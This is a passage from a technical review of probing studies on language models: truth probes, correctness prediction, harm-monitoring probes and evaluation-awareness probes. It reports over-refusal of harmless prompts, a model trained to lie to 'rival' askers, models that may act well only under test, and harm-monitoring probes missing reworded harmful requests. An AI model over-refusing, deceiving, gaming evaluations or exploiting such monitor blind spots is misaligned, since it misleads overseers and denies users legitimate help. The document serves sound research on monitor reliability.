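- **Counting.** A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUC of 0.57 on similar statements about five. A probe trained on five cities reached 0.82, so the information was there, but the first probe could not use it.
- **Longer arithmetic.** Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.
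- **Instructions.** When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and probes trained without it failed at some layers.

Statements about more cities are also longer, so length may contribute to the drop in the first case. These results also do not show what happens in larger models or in models that reason before they answer.

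### Typos, word order and translation

All the tests so far keep the probe fixed and change the statements. If the probe then fails, it may be relying on the exact wording while the model still separates true from false statements along some other direction. Or the model's representation may depend on the wording, so that true and false statements are no longer separate once the wording changes.

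Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe on each altered version of the statements and testing it on other statements altered in the same way. If the new probe also does badly, a direction learned from the original wording can't be the cause.

They tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and from three sets of questions paired with right or wrong answers: OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning; TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; and MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. The alterations included:

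- one to five typing errors;
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters;
- negation, which reverses the correct label;
- the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- machine translation into French or Spanish.

To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity. For a text with tokens *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>N</sub>*, this is

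$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data are public, statements with high perplexity also tended to contain word sequences that are rare in the training data.

The probes for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, but AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUC against perplexity for each model and dataset. The table gives some of the slopes for the nonlinear probe, where a more negative slope means a steeper decline.

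| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The size of these declines is unclear. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with a single predictor a standardised slope cannot be steeper than −1. The slopes may be percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity. If so, comparing models is risky because each model computes its own perplexity, and the same loss of AUC produces a steeper slope for a model whose perplexity barely rises when the text changes. The largest Llama model looks the least robust and Gemma the most, but this could partly reflect their perplexities.

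AUC also declined on the MMLU questions that the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly, so the decline is not limited to facts the model had failed to learn. AUC started higher on these questions but fell about as steeply as on the full set. By topic, AUC declined much faster on high school world history (slope −2.04) than on sociology (−0.57), though the history questions are also about ten times as long.

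Some of the decline may come from the way the test was designed. A typing error in "Scandium" can make it unclear which element the statement is about, and then no representation of truth could reliably classify it. The researchers also chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although a model might need more layers to process garbled text. The decline after translation is harder to attribute to the test. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it lowered AUC more than the other changes would at the same perplexity. Translation errors or weaker performance in French and Spanish could still play a part.

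Negation did not hurt the retrained probes' performance. Haller and colleagues infer that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not the models' representations. But retraining makes this test too easy. If every statement in the training set is negated, a probe can succeed by learning to label a statement false when its names are closely associated. This requires only *c* with the sign reversed, so the probe's success does not show that the model represents truth the same way with and without negation.

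### A direction from models trained to answer wrongly

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" variant was fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the "dishonest" variant on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe trained to distinguish the two variants by their activations reached a best AUC of at least 0.9997 for every model.

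Zolfaghari then reworded 106 questions using three methods: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. On the reworded questions, AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for all models and methods. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased.

The probe only had to tell two models apart, not true from false statements within one model, so this is not a general result about truth. Almost any further training leaves detectable traces in a model. When Zolfaghari trained two more variants on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The direction that separated these variants overlapped little with the honesty direction, but removing it still made the honesty probe somewhat less confident. As Zolfaghari points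 out, the design also gives no reason to think that the dishonest variant knew the right answers and suppressed them.

The conclusion about phrasing is also doubtful. Without retraining, the same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU questions, which differ from the TruthfulQA questions in wording and subject. A direction tied to the phrasing of particular questions should have failed there too. Replacing a few words also reduced the probe's performance as much as translating the whole question twice, which is odd. Perhaps the reworded inputs differed from the originals in some way besides their phrasing.

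### When two labels always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies a more general form of the problem with association and truth. The study uses a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its instructions. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
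| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so training on either gives the same probe. Even a perfect score on any number of further conversations with allies cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The two readings come apart only with rivals, where one label is the reverse of the other. Reversing the labels turns an AUC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so

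$$\text{AUC for the prescribed answer} = 1 - \text{AUC for the truth}$$

A probe that scores far below chance at detecting the truth is, by definition, a good detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu shows that such a low score does not imply that a model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it, although researchers have interpreted low scores this way.

In the main experiment, training with rewards led a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to lie to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned new letters to the two answers, so the probe could not simply detect the letter the model was about to produce. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and who was asking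 gives the true bit in all four rows of the table, so the second probe could not have relied on such a sum.

The shared labels do not determine whether a probe will reverse. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes trained on allies did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

The probe may have scored perfectly by reading a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. With a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer. This is evidence against simple copying, but that model lied to rivals only some of the time. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples,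 and it needed labelled cases of deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have. Crossed designs, which vary two candidate properties separately, depend on such cases.

Retraining a probe for each instruction can also make it look as if some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each one, trained a new probe on the conversations with allies. The new probes' AUC for the truth with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once with a separate instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were 100% accurate with allies.

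## Predicting whether a model will answer correctly

Some probes use a model's activations on a question to predict whether its answer will be right, whereas truth probes use activations on a finished statement. The researcher records the activation at the last token of each question, then grades the model's answer. These grades are the probe's labels, so the same question can be labelled "right" for one model and "wrong" for another.

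A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly by learning from graded answers which questions are hard for almost any model. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the activations, recorded before the model answers, reveal whether the model has stored the fact. A probe that could detect this would be useful in practice, because a system could decline a question instead of answering it wrongly.

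### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways to predict a model's errors from the question alone.

One cue a probe can use is the question's subject area. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict failure for every history question. It will then be wrong about the history questions the model can answer, perhaps those about Abraham Lincoln.

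The type of question also affects accuracy, because a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question. On Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowd workers, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 73% of the yes/no questions right but only 40% of those that ask for a number.

Incomplete answer keys are a less obvious problem. In one dataset, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, the probe can learn to predict "wrong" for any question about a field of work.

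A probe can predict that a model will do badly on history questions even if the model has no self-knowledge about being bad at history. The activations only need to show that a question is about history, because the probe can learn from the grades that this model does badly on such questions, much as a probe can learn from its labels where each country is.

### Subtracting a question-only score

To measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a single vector. They trained a classifier on sBERT's vectors to predict which questions Llama would get right. This classifier learns about Llama only from the grades. They then estimated the contribution of Llama's self-knowledge as

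$$\text{AUC}(\text{probe on Llama's activations}) - \text{AUC}(\text{classifier on sBERT's vectors})$$

The probe and the question-only classifier were small neural networks with the same design. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets and was highest on ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts. The table shows the ParaRel results, with differences calculated before rounding.

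| Model and test questions | Probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, familiar domains | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| 8 billion, unseen domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| 70 billion, familiar domains | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.039 |
| 70 billion, unseen domains | 0.687 | 0.533 | 0.154 |

The "domains" are almost certainly ParaRel's relations. ParaRel, from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), organises its facts by relation and treats 31 relations as having one correct object per subject. *R-Tuning* (2023) turned the facts into 25,133 questions in 31 domains. It used the first 15 domains for training and familiar test questions, and the other 16 for unseen test questions. Its example questions ask about citizenship, headquarters and native language, and Seo and colleagues give "field of work" as an example of a domain.

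The high scores on familiar domains may therefore largely reflect which relation a question is about. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about capitals and 20% of an equal number of questions about birthplaces. A rule that predicts "right" for every capital and "wrong" for every birthplace has an AUC of 0.80, even though it does not distinguish the capitals the model knows from those it doesn't. Seo and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on ParaRel varies this way, with many domains close to 0% or 100%.

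With unseen relations, the question-only classifier does little better than chance, while the probe still reaches about 0.70. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes make more use of the model's own state when shortcuts are less helpful. Their results on another dataset, made up of requests to explain people, places and works, suggest the opposite, because the difference between the probe and the classifier fell from 0.153 to 0.067 when the domains were new.

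### Why the difference is hard to interpret

AUC values do not add up. Suppose the question and the model's own state provide independent signals, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If *z* is the point on the standard bell curve with a share of the area equal to the AUC to its left, then

$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_{\text{question}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2$$

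Two independent signals that each have an AUC of 0.80 would have a combined AUC of only about 0.88. Subtracting the first signal's AUC from the combined AUC would leave 0.08 for the second, although it predicts equally well.

Applied to the 8-billion-parameter model on familiar domains, the formula gives

$$z_{\text{model}} = \sqrt{1.214^2 - 0.939^2} \approx 0.77$$

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.78 for the model's own signal. On unseen domains, the same calculation gives 0.69. Subtraction makes the contribution of self-knowledge look twice as large on unseen domains, but under these assumptions the signal is actually weaker there. The two signals are probably not independent, so 0.78 and 0.69 are not reliable estimates either. They show that the comparison between familiar and unseen domains depends on how one separates the signals.

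The choice of encoder also matters, because a small encoder may miss cues in the question that Llama picks up, such as an ambiguous phrase. Subtraction then counts those cues as self-knowledge.

Seo and colleagues assume that their encoder, sBERT, is too small to hold much knowledge, but it may still have learned that Albert Einstein is better known than the tennis player Blaine Willenborg. Fame helps predict which facts Llama has stored. If Llama's assessment of its own knowledge depends partly on how familiar a name is, subtracting sBERT's score removes some of the self-knowledge that the method is supposed to measure.

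Seo and colleagues also told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On familiar ParaRel domains, this single number had an AUC of only 0.692 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On unseen domains it reached 0.731, slightly better than the probe, which uses thousands of inputs. This is better evidence than the subtraction that the model's state carries some information about its knowledge, because a classifier could learn little about a question's subject from the average.

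### Probes that transfer to new questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) present evidence for self-knowledge. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a simple probe. Like the pain direction, the probe's direction is the difference between two averages, the model's average activation on questions it got right and its average activation on questions it got wrong.

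They trained the probe only on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested it on other datasets. For comparison, they trained a linear question-only predictor on vectors from one of OpenAI's text encoders. The table shows the range of AUC across the six models.

| Test questions | Question only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
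| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe did better than the question-only predictor for every model on birth years, cities and arithmetic, and for five of the six on medals. The results for cities and birth years are particularly useful because every question in each set asks about the same relation, so the probe cannot succeed just by recognising the relation, as it might on ParaRel.

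The direction could still respond to how well known a name is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about the writer A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model's answer was off by ten years. When models replied "I don't know", their activations tended to lie at the low end of the direction. These results fit a signal for familiarity or confidence, which usually goes with knowing the answer but is not the same thing.

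On TriviaQA itself, the question-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. A nonlinear version of the predictor beat the probe for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. The method of Seo and colleagues would then give self-knowledge a negative contribution, which is impossible if that contribution is a share of the probe's success. The contribution comes out negative because the question-only predictor is flexible and has a strong encoder, while the probe is deliberately simple.

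Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's abilities that is missing from the question's vector, but their results support the narrower conclusion that the probe's rule transfers better. Both methods learned from trivia, and a question-only predictor trained on the grades for city questions might do much better on cities. It could in principle be perfect, because the models in this study always gave their most probable answer, so the text of the question determined whether the answer was right.

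Training on other datasets also gave mixed results. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, and some transferred poorly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that these directions captured cues specific to individual datasets.

### Comparing a model with other models

If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage when they fine-tuned whole models to make the prediction. Given only the MMLU questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters predicted whether its own answers were right with 77.6% accuracy, while a Qwen model of similar size predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy. However, Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would do about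 as well, which makes these two accuracies weak evidence about self-knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison using probes scored by AUC. They trained the probes to predict one model's errors, either from that model's own activations or from those of other models reading the same question. On the full test sets, using the model's own activations usually gave no advantage.

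They argue that this comparison can hide real self-knowledge. The models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so if Gemma's activations show that it will answer a question correctly, they also suggest that Llama will. A probe on Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's correctness about as well as a probe on Llama's own, even if both models have self-knowledge.

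Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, probes using the model's own activations did better for factual knowledge, but not for mathematics. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions, the advantage averaged over layers was only 0.015 to 0.034 for four models. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts.

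The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because the test puts Gemma's probe at a disadvantage. The probe has learned to treat a sign that Gemma knows the answer as a sign that Llama got it right, but whenever the models disagree, it means that Llama got it wrong. Some of the gap therefore comes from Gemma's signal lowering the probe's accuracy. The gap would still be evidence of self-knowledge, but partly of Gemma's self-knowledge rather than only Llama's.

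### Exams, mathematics and code

How well the question's text alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly varies greatly by task. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to encode whether its answers would be right. On a set of reasoning tasks, a probe of the model's activations had an AUC of 0.81 before the model answered, compared with 0.74 for a classifier that read only the question's text. On medical exam questions, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.53. Reading the activation at the end of the answer raised the probe's AUC to 0.92 on the reasoning tasks and 0.83 on the medical questions, which suggests that much of the evidence became available only once the model had answered.

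*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with two simpler predictors, one based on TF-IDF word scores and one on question length. The table shows some of the AUC values.

| Task and model | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
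| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes usually did better, but their lead on code was small, and a simpler predictor beat them in two of these cases. Probes trained on mathematics clearly can work, so the failure on GSM8K in *No Answer Needed* shows only that a direction learned from trivia does not transfer to those math problems.

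Probes could also predict how hard students had found each problem, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A general property of the question is therefore easier to read from the activations than the model's own chance of success. But the activations also contain information specific to the model, because probes trained on GPT-OSS's results predicted its failures better than the students' results did. The probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer, perhaps because success then depends more on what the model generates after the question.

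*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with baselines that included a rough difficulty category. Activations improved prediction accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and lowered it by 2.5 points among obscure questions. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

The most direct way to rule out cues in the question is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that write out their reasoning. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, the activations added little to a baseline that included the question's difficulty. They could still help distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same question, which difficulty cannot do because it is the same for both. But the two attempts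 contain different words, so a word-only baseline for this test would have to include the reasoning as well as the question.

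## Probes for harmful requests and for test conditions

Developers also use probes as safety monitors. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes them as a standard tool for watching language models in real time. The probe flags requests that appear harmful, and it adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. A monitor that relies on a word cue such as "kill" will stop a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and it may miss a dangerous request in polite language.

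### High scores that vanish on other datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out requests from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The probes still classified 79 to 95% of the ordinary requests correctly, but they missed at least 69% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and at least 56% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections. In the worst cases accuracy fell by 99 points, as with one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that went from 99.4% on familiar data to 0.4% on AdvBench.

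Random guessing would have flagged about half of the AdvBench requests as harmful, so this probe had learned a rule that classified most of them as harmless. Grammar may be the reason. The harmful training requests were mostly questions, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of instructions like "Give three tips for staying healthy". AdvBench also consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify its requests as harmless.

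These accuracies also depend on the probe's threshold for classifying a request as harmful. A probe may score the harmful requests in a new dataset higher than the harmless ones, yet place nearly all the harmful ones below its threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one dataset caught only 19 to 34% in another, although the probes' AUC there was still 0.67 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and not AUC for their new datasets, so their probes may have separated harmful from harmless requests better than an accuracy of 0.4% suggests, though a monitor with that threshold would still have been useless.

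### Three tests of what the probes respond to

Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes relied on wording, so they first tested how accurate a classifier could be using wording alone. They counted n-grams (sequences of *n* words) and gave the counts to Naive Bayes, the same simple method that could guess many of LAMA's answers from names. Using single words and pairs of words, its accuracy on familiar data was 0.84 to 1.00, and above 0.95 for most combinations of datasets. The language model's activations were therefore hardly necessary for a high score.

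For the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On the rewritten AdvBench requests, the probe for the smallest Gemma model was 24.4% accurate, wrongly flagging about 76% as harmful. Across all models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites.

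GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing too. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the probes wrongly flagged.

| Model | Source of the requests | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | AdvBench | 75.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | HarmBench | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AdvBench | 79.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | HarmBench | 79.0 | 2.0 |
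| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | AdvBench | 73.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | HarmBench | 63.5 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on instructional phrasing. The first column of results supports this, but the percentages imply that the test used all 200 HarmBench rewrites, and the probe had apparently trained on the originals of about four fifths of them. Many rewrites were therefore near copies of requests the probe had learned to flag, which makes false alarms more likely than for new requests in the same style.

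The second column is weaker evidence. The same kind of probe classified most harmful requests from an unfamiliar dataset as harmless, so it may classify almost any unfamiliar text that way. If so, it would classify the paraphrases as harmless regardless of what it had learned about phrasing. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would settle this, because a probe that detects harm should still flag the paraphrased versions.

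The third test uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest, a set of prompts designed to find models that refuse too much, includes harmless questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of its harmless prompts. Since these are also questions, some of the false alarms may come from the phrasing rather than the alarming words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a set that better separates these two causes.

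For this set, a language model replaced one or two words in each of a number of ordinary Alpaca instructions with violent- or criminal-sounding ones, so the phrasing still resembles that of a harmless dataset. In a check of ten pairs, about two of the rewrites were weak.

### What the tests say about the activations

The Naive Bayes result does not show that the probes count words, because a probe that detects harm would also score close to 100% on these datasets. The other two tests are more informative because a probe that detects harm and one that relies on wording would give different answers on them.

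A second objection is that the training data did not separate style from harm. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, one style of request was always harmful and another was always harmless, so a probe could fit the labels by detecting style alone. Similarly, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot separate the truth from the prescribed answer. On this view, the probe failed because of how it was trained, and the activations may still contain a usable signal for harm.

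Wang and colleagues agree that the models themselves can recognise harm. When they asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. But a word counter can also sort most of these original requests, so asking whether the requests about bread recipes and Python processes were safe would have been a better test.

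Like a probe, a model can rely on alarming words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that a model given a standard form of safety training refused 98.67% of 150 harmful requests, but also 94.67% of 150 harmless ones that kept the same sensitive vocabulary. Even a perfect probe of what this model treats as harmful would raise false alarms on such harmless requests, because the model itself misclassifies them.

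*The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent by removing the most predictive words from the requests. AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Something in the altered texts therefore still distinguished the two groups, but the probes ranked them in the wrong order, as the reversed truth probes did.

### Training on requests that share their words

If the training data are at fault, a probe should do better when trained on harmful and harmless requests that use the same words. XSTest allows this test because it pairs its harmless prompts with harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest's 450 prompts and tested them only on types of prompt missing from the training data. The probes on four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best of several text-only classifiers, which counted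 sequences of three to five characters.

The probes did worse on OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The table shows the results for probes trained on XSTest.

| Model | AUC of the text-only classifier | AUC of the probe | Alarming but harmless requests flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 35 |
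| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 29 |

The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the false alarms are specific to requests that sound dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from a moderation procedure and are open to dispute, so some of the requests labeled harmless may be harmful.

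The probes' lead over the text-only classifier may also overstate how much they detect beyond the words themselves, because Tsatsos did not test averaged word vectors, which did much better than keyword counts in the experiments on pain.

Wu and Wei separate words from labels on a much larger scale, with six datasets of up to a million examples each. Every dataset consists of minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. For harmful requests, the language model Claude rewrote each request from a public dataset and produced a harmless twin that kept as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money". Word cues can still remain if a word like "never" keeps appearing on the same side of the pairs, so Wu and Wei tracked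 such words while generating the data and had later pairs use them on the other side.

Wu and Wei's own datasets were much harder for probes than some public safety datasets, on which probes scored almost perfectly after only 32 labelled examples. Wu and Wei attribute those scores to labels that can be read from the words alone. On their own datasets, scores rose gradually with the number of examples and the size of the model. For true and false statements, the best AUC was 0.82 with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters and 0.94 with one of 72 billion. The small model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the large one about 240. The distinction is evidently easier to extract from larger models, which would not have been visible on a dataset where every probe does well.

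*The Illusion of Intent* also reports better results from paired training on requests with shared vocabulary, though only from a preliminary pilot.

### Recognising the dataset

Even when the words are balanced, a probe can use a shortcut by learning which dataset a request comes from, because datasets differ in length, layout, spelling and typical subjects. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this with 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary texts. Many contained only one class, so recognising the dataset was enough to determine the label. A linear classifier identified the dataset from a Llama model's activations with 89% accuracy.

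Fomin then tested the probe on this model using a random split, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data, and got an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC was 0.912. For three other models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Single-class datasets were not the only cause of the drop, because accuracy also fell on most datasets containing both classes, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

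Seven standard remedies made little difference, and one of them, removing the directions that best identified the dataset, lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, so one cannot delete the first without losing some of the second.

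### Tests and everyday prompts

Researchers have also used probes to study whether a model can tell when it is being tested. If it can, it might behave well only during tests, which would make safety evaluations less reliable. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from everyday ones in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They took this as a sign that the model represents the difference.

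Test prompts also look different. Many are exam questions with four lettered options, while everyday users mostly write free text. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, set out to separate the purpose of a prompt from its format with a two-by-two design:

| Format | Test | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like | Questions from three standard tests (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | Everyday prompts rewritten as exam questions |
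| Free text | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test | Prompts that users wrote to a chatbot (ShareGPT) |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, with instructions to keep the content of the user's request and not to mention a test. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the ordinary exam questions and everyday prompts, so that a probe could not use length to tell them apart.

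Researchers ordinarily train such a probe on only the top left and bottom right cells, where purpose and format agree. Devbunova compared this with paired training, which uses all four cells, so that each format occurs with both purposes. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Exam questions | Dialogue lines | Everyday prompts | Everyday prompts in exam format |
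|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted everyday prompts and all the dialogue lines, as expected if it responded only to format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote everyday prompts in a more formal tone but kept them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so the tone was not the cue.

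Format is a surface cue but not a lexical one, because the same arrangement of text, such as a question followed by four options, can contain any vocabulary. A baseline that counts only content words could miss it, although one that also counts labels like "Options:" would detect part of it.

Paired training reduced the error on reformatted prompts from 94.5% to 7.2% without changing the language model. The activations already contained a way to separate the groups, but the ordinary probe had not learned it. A probe's failure on new data therefore does not show that the information is absent from the activations.

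### What the paired probe may have learned

It is less clear that the paired probe detects tests. Each of the four cells has its own source, and Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the same material. Suppose the activations contain a signal *q* for each source. A linear probe could then use the score

$$s = q_{\text{exams}} + q_{\text{dialogues}} - q_{\text{chats}} - q_{\text{rewrites}}$$

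and get nearly everything right without representing purpose at all. Fomin's results suggest that such signals are easy to find.

The dialogue lines make this explanation more plausible. The paired probe classified 100% of them as tests, although an opening line from a conversation contains little that would reveal a test, and Devbunova calls these lines an approximation. The probe could have relied on their style, but hardly on their purpose. The reformatted prompts raise the opposite problem. A user's request with four lettered options added looks like an exam question to a human reader too, and it is labelled as everyday use only because of where it came from. The ordinary probe classified 94.5% of these prompts as tests, which is an error by that label but perhaps a reasonable judgement of the text.

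Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks built to test models. Neither probe classified any of these prompts as a test. The paired probe may have had no signal for sources absent from its training data, or the prompts may look like requests from malicious users. Leaving out a whole source during training, as Fomin did, would test the paired probe more fairly than a random split.

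### Follow-ups from June and August 2026

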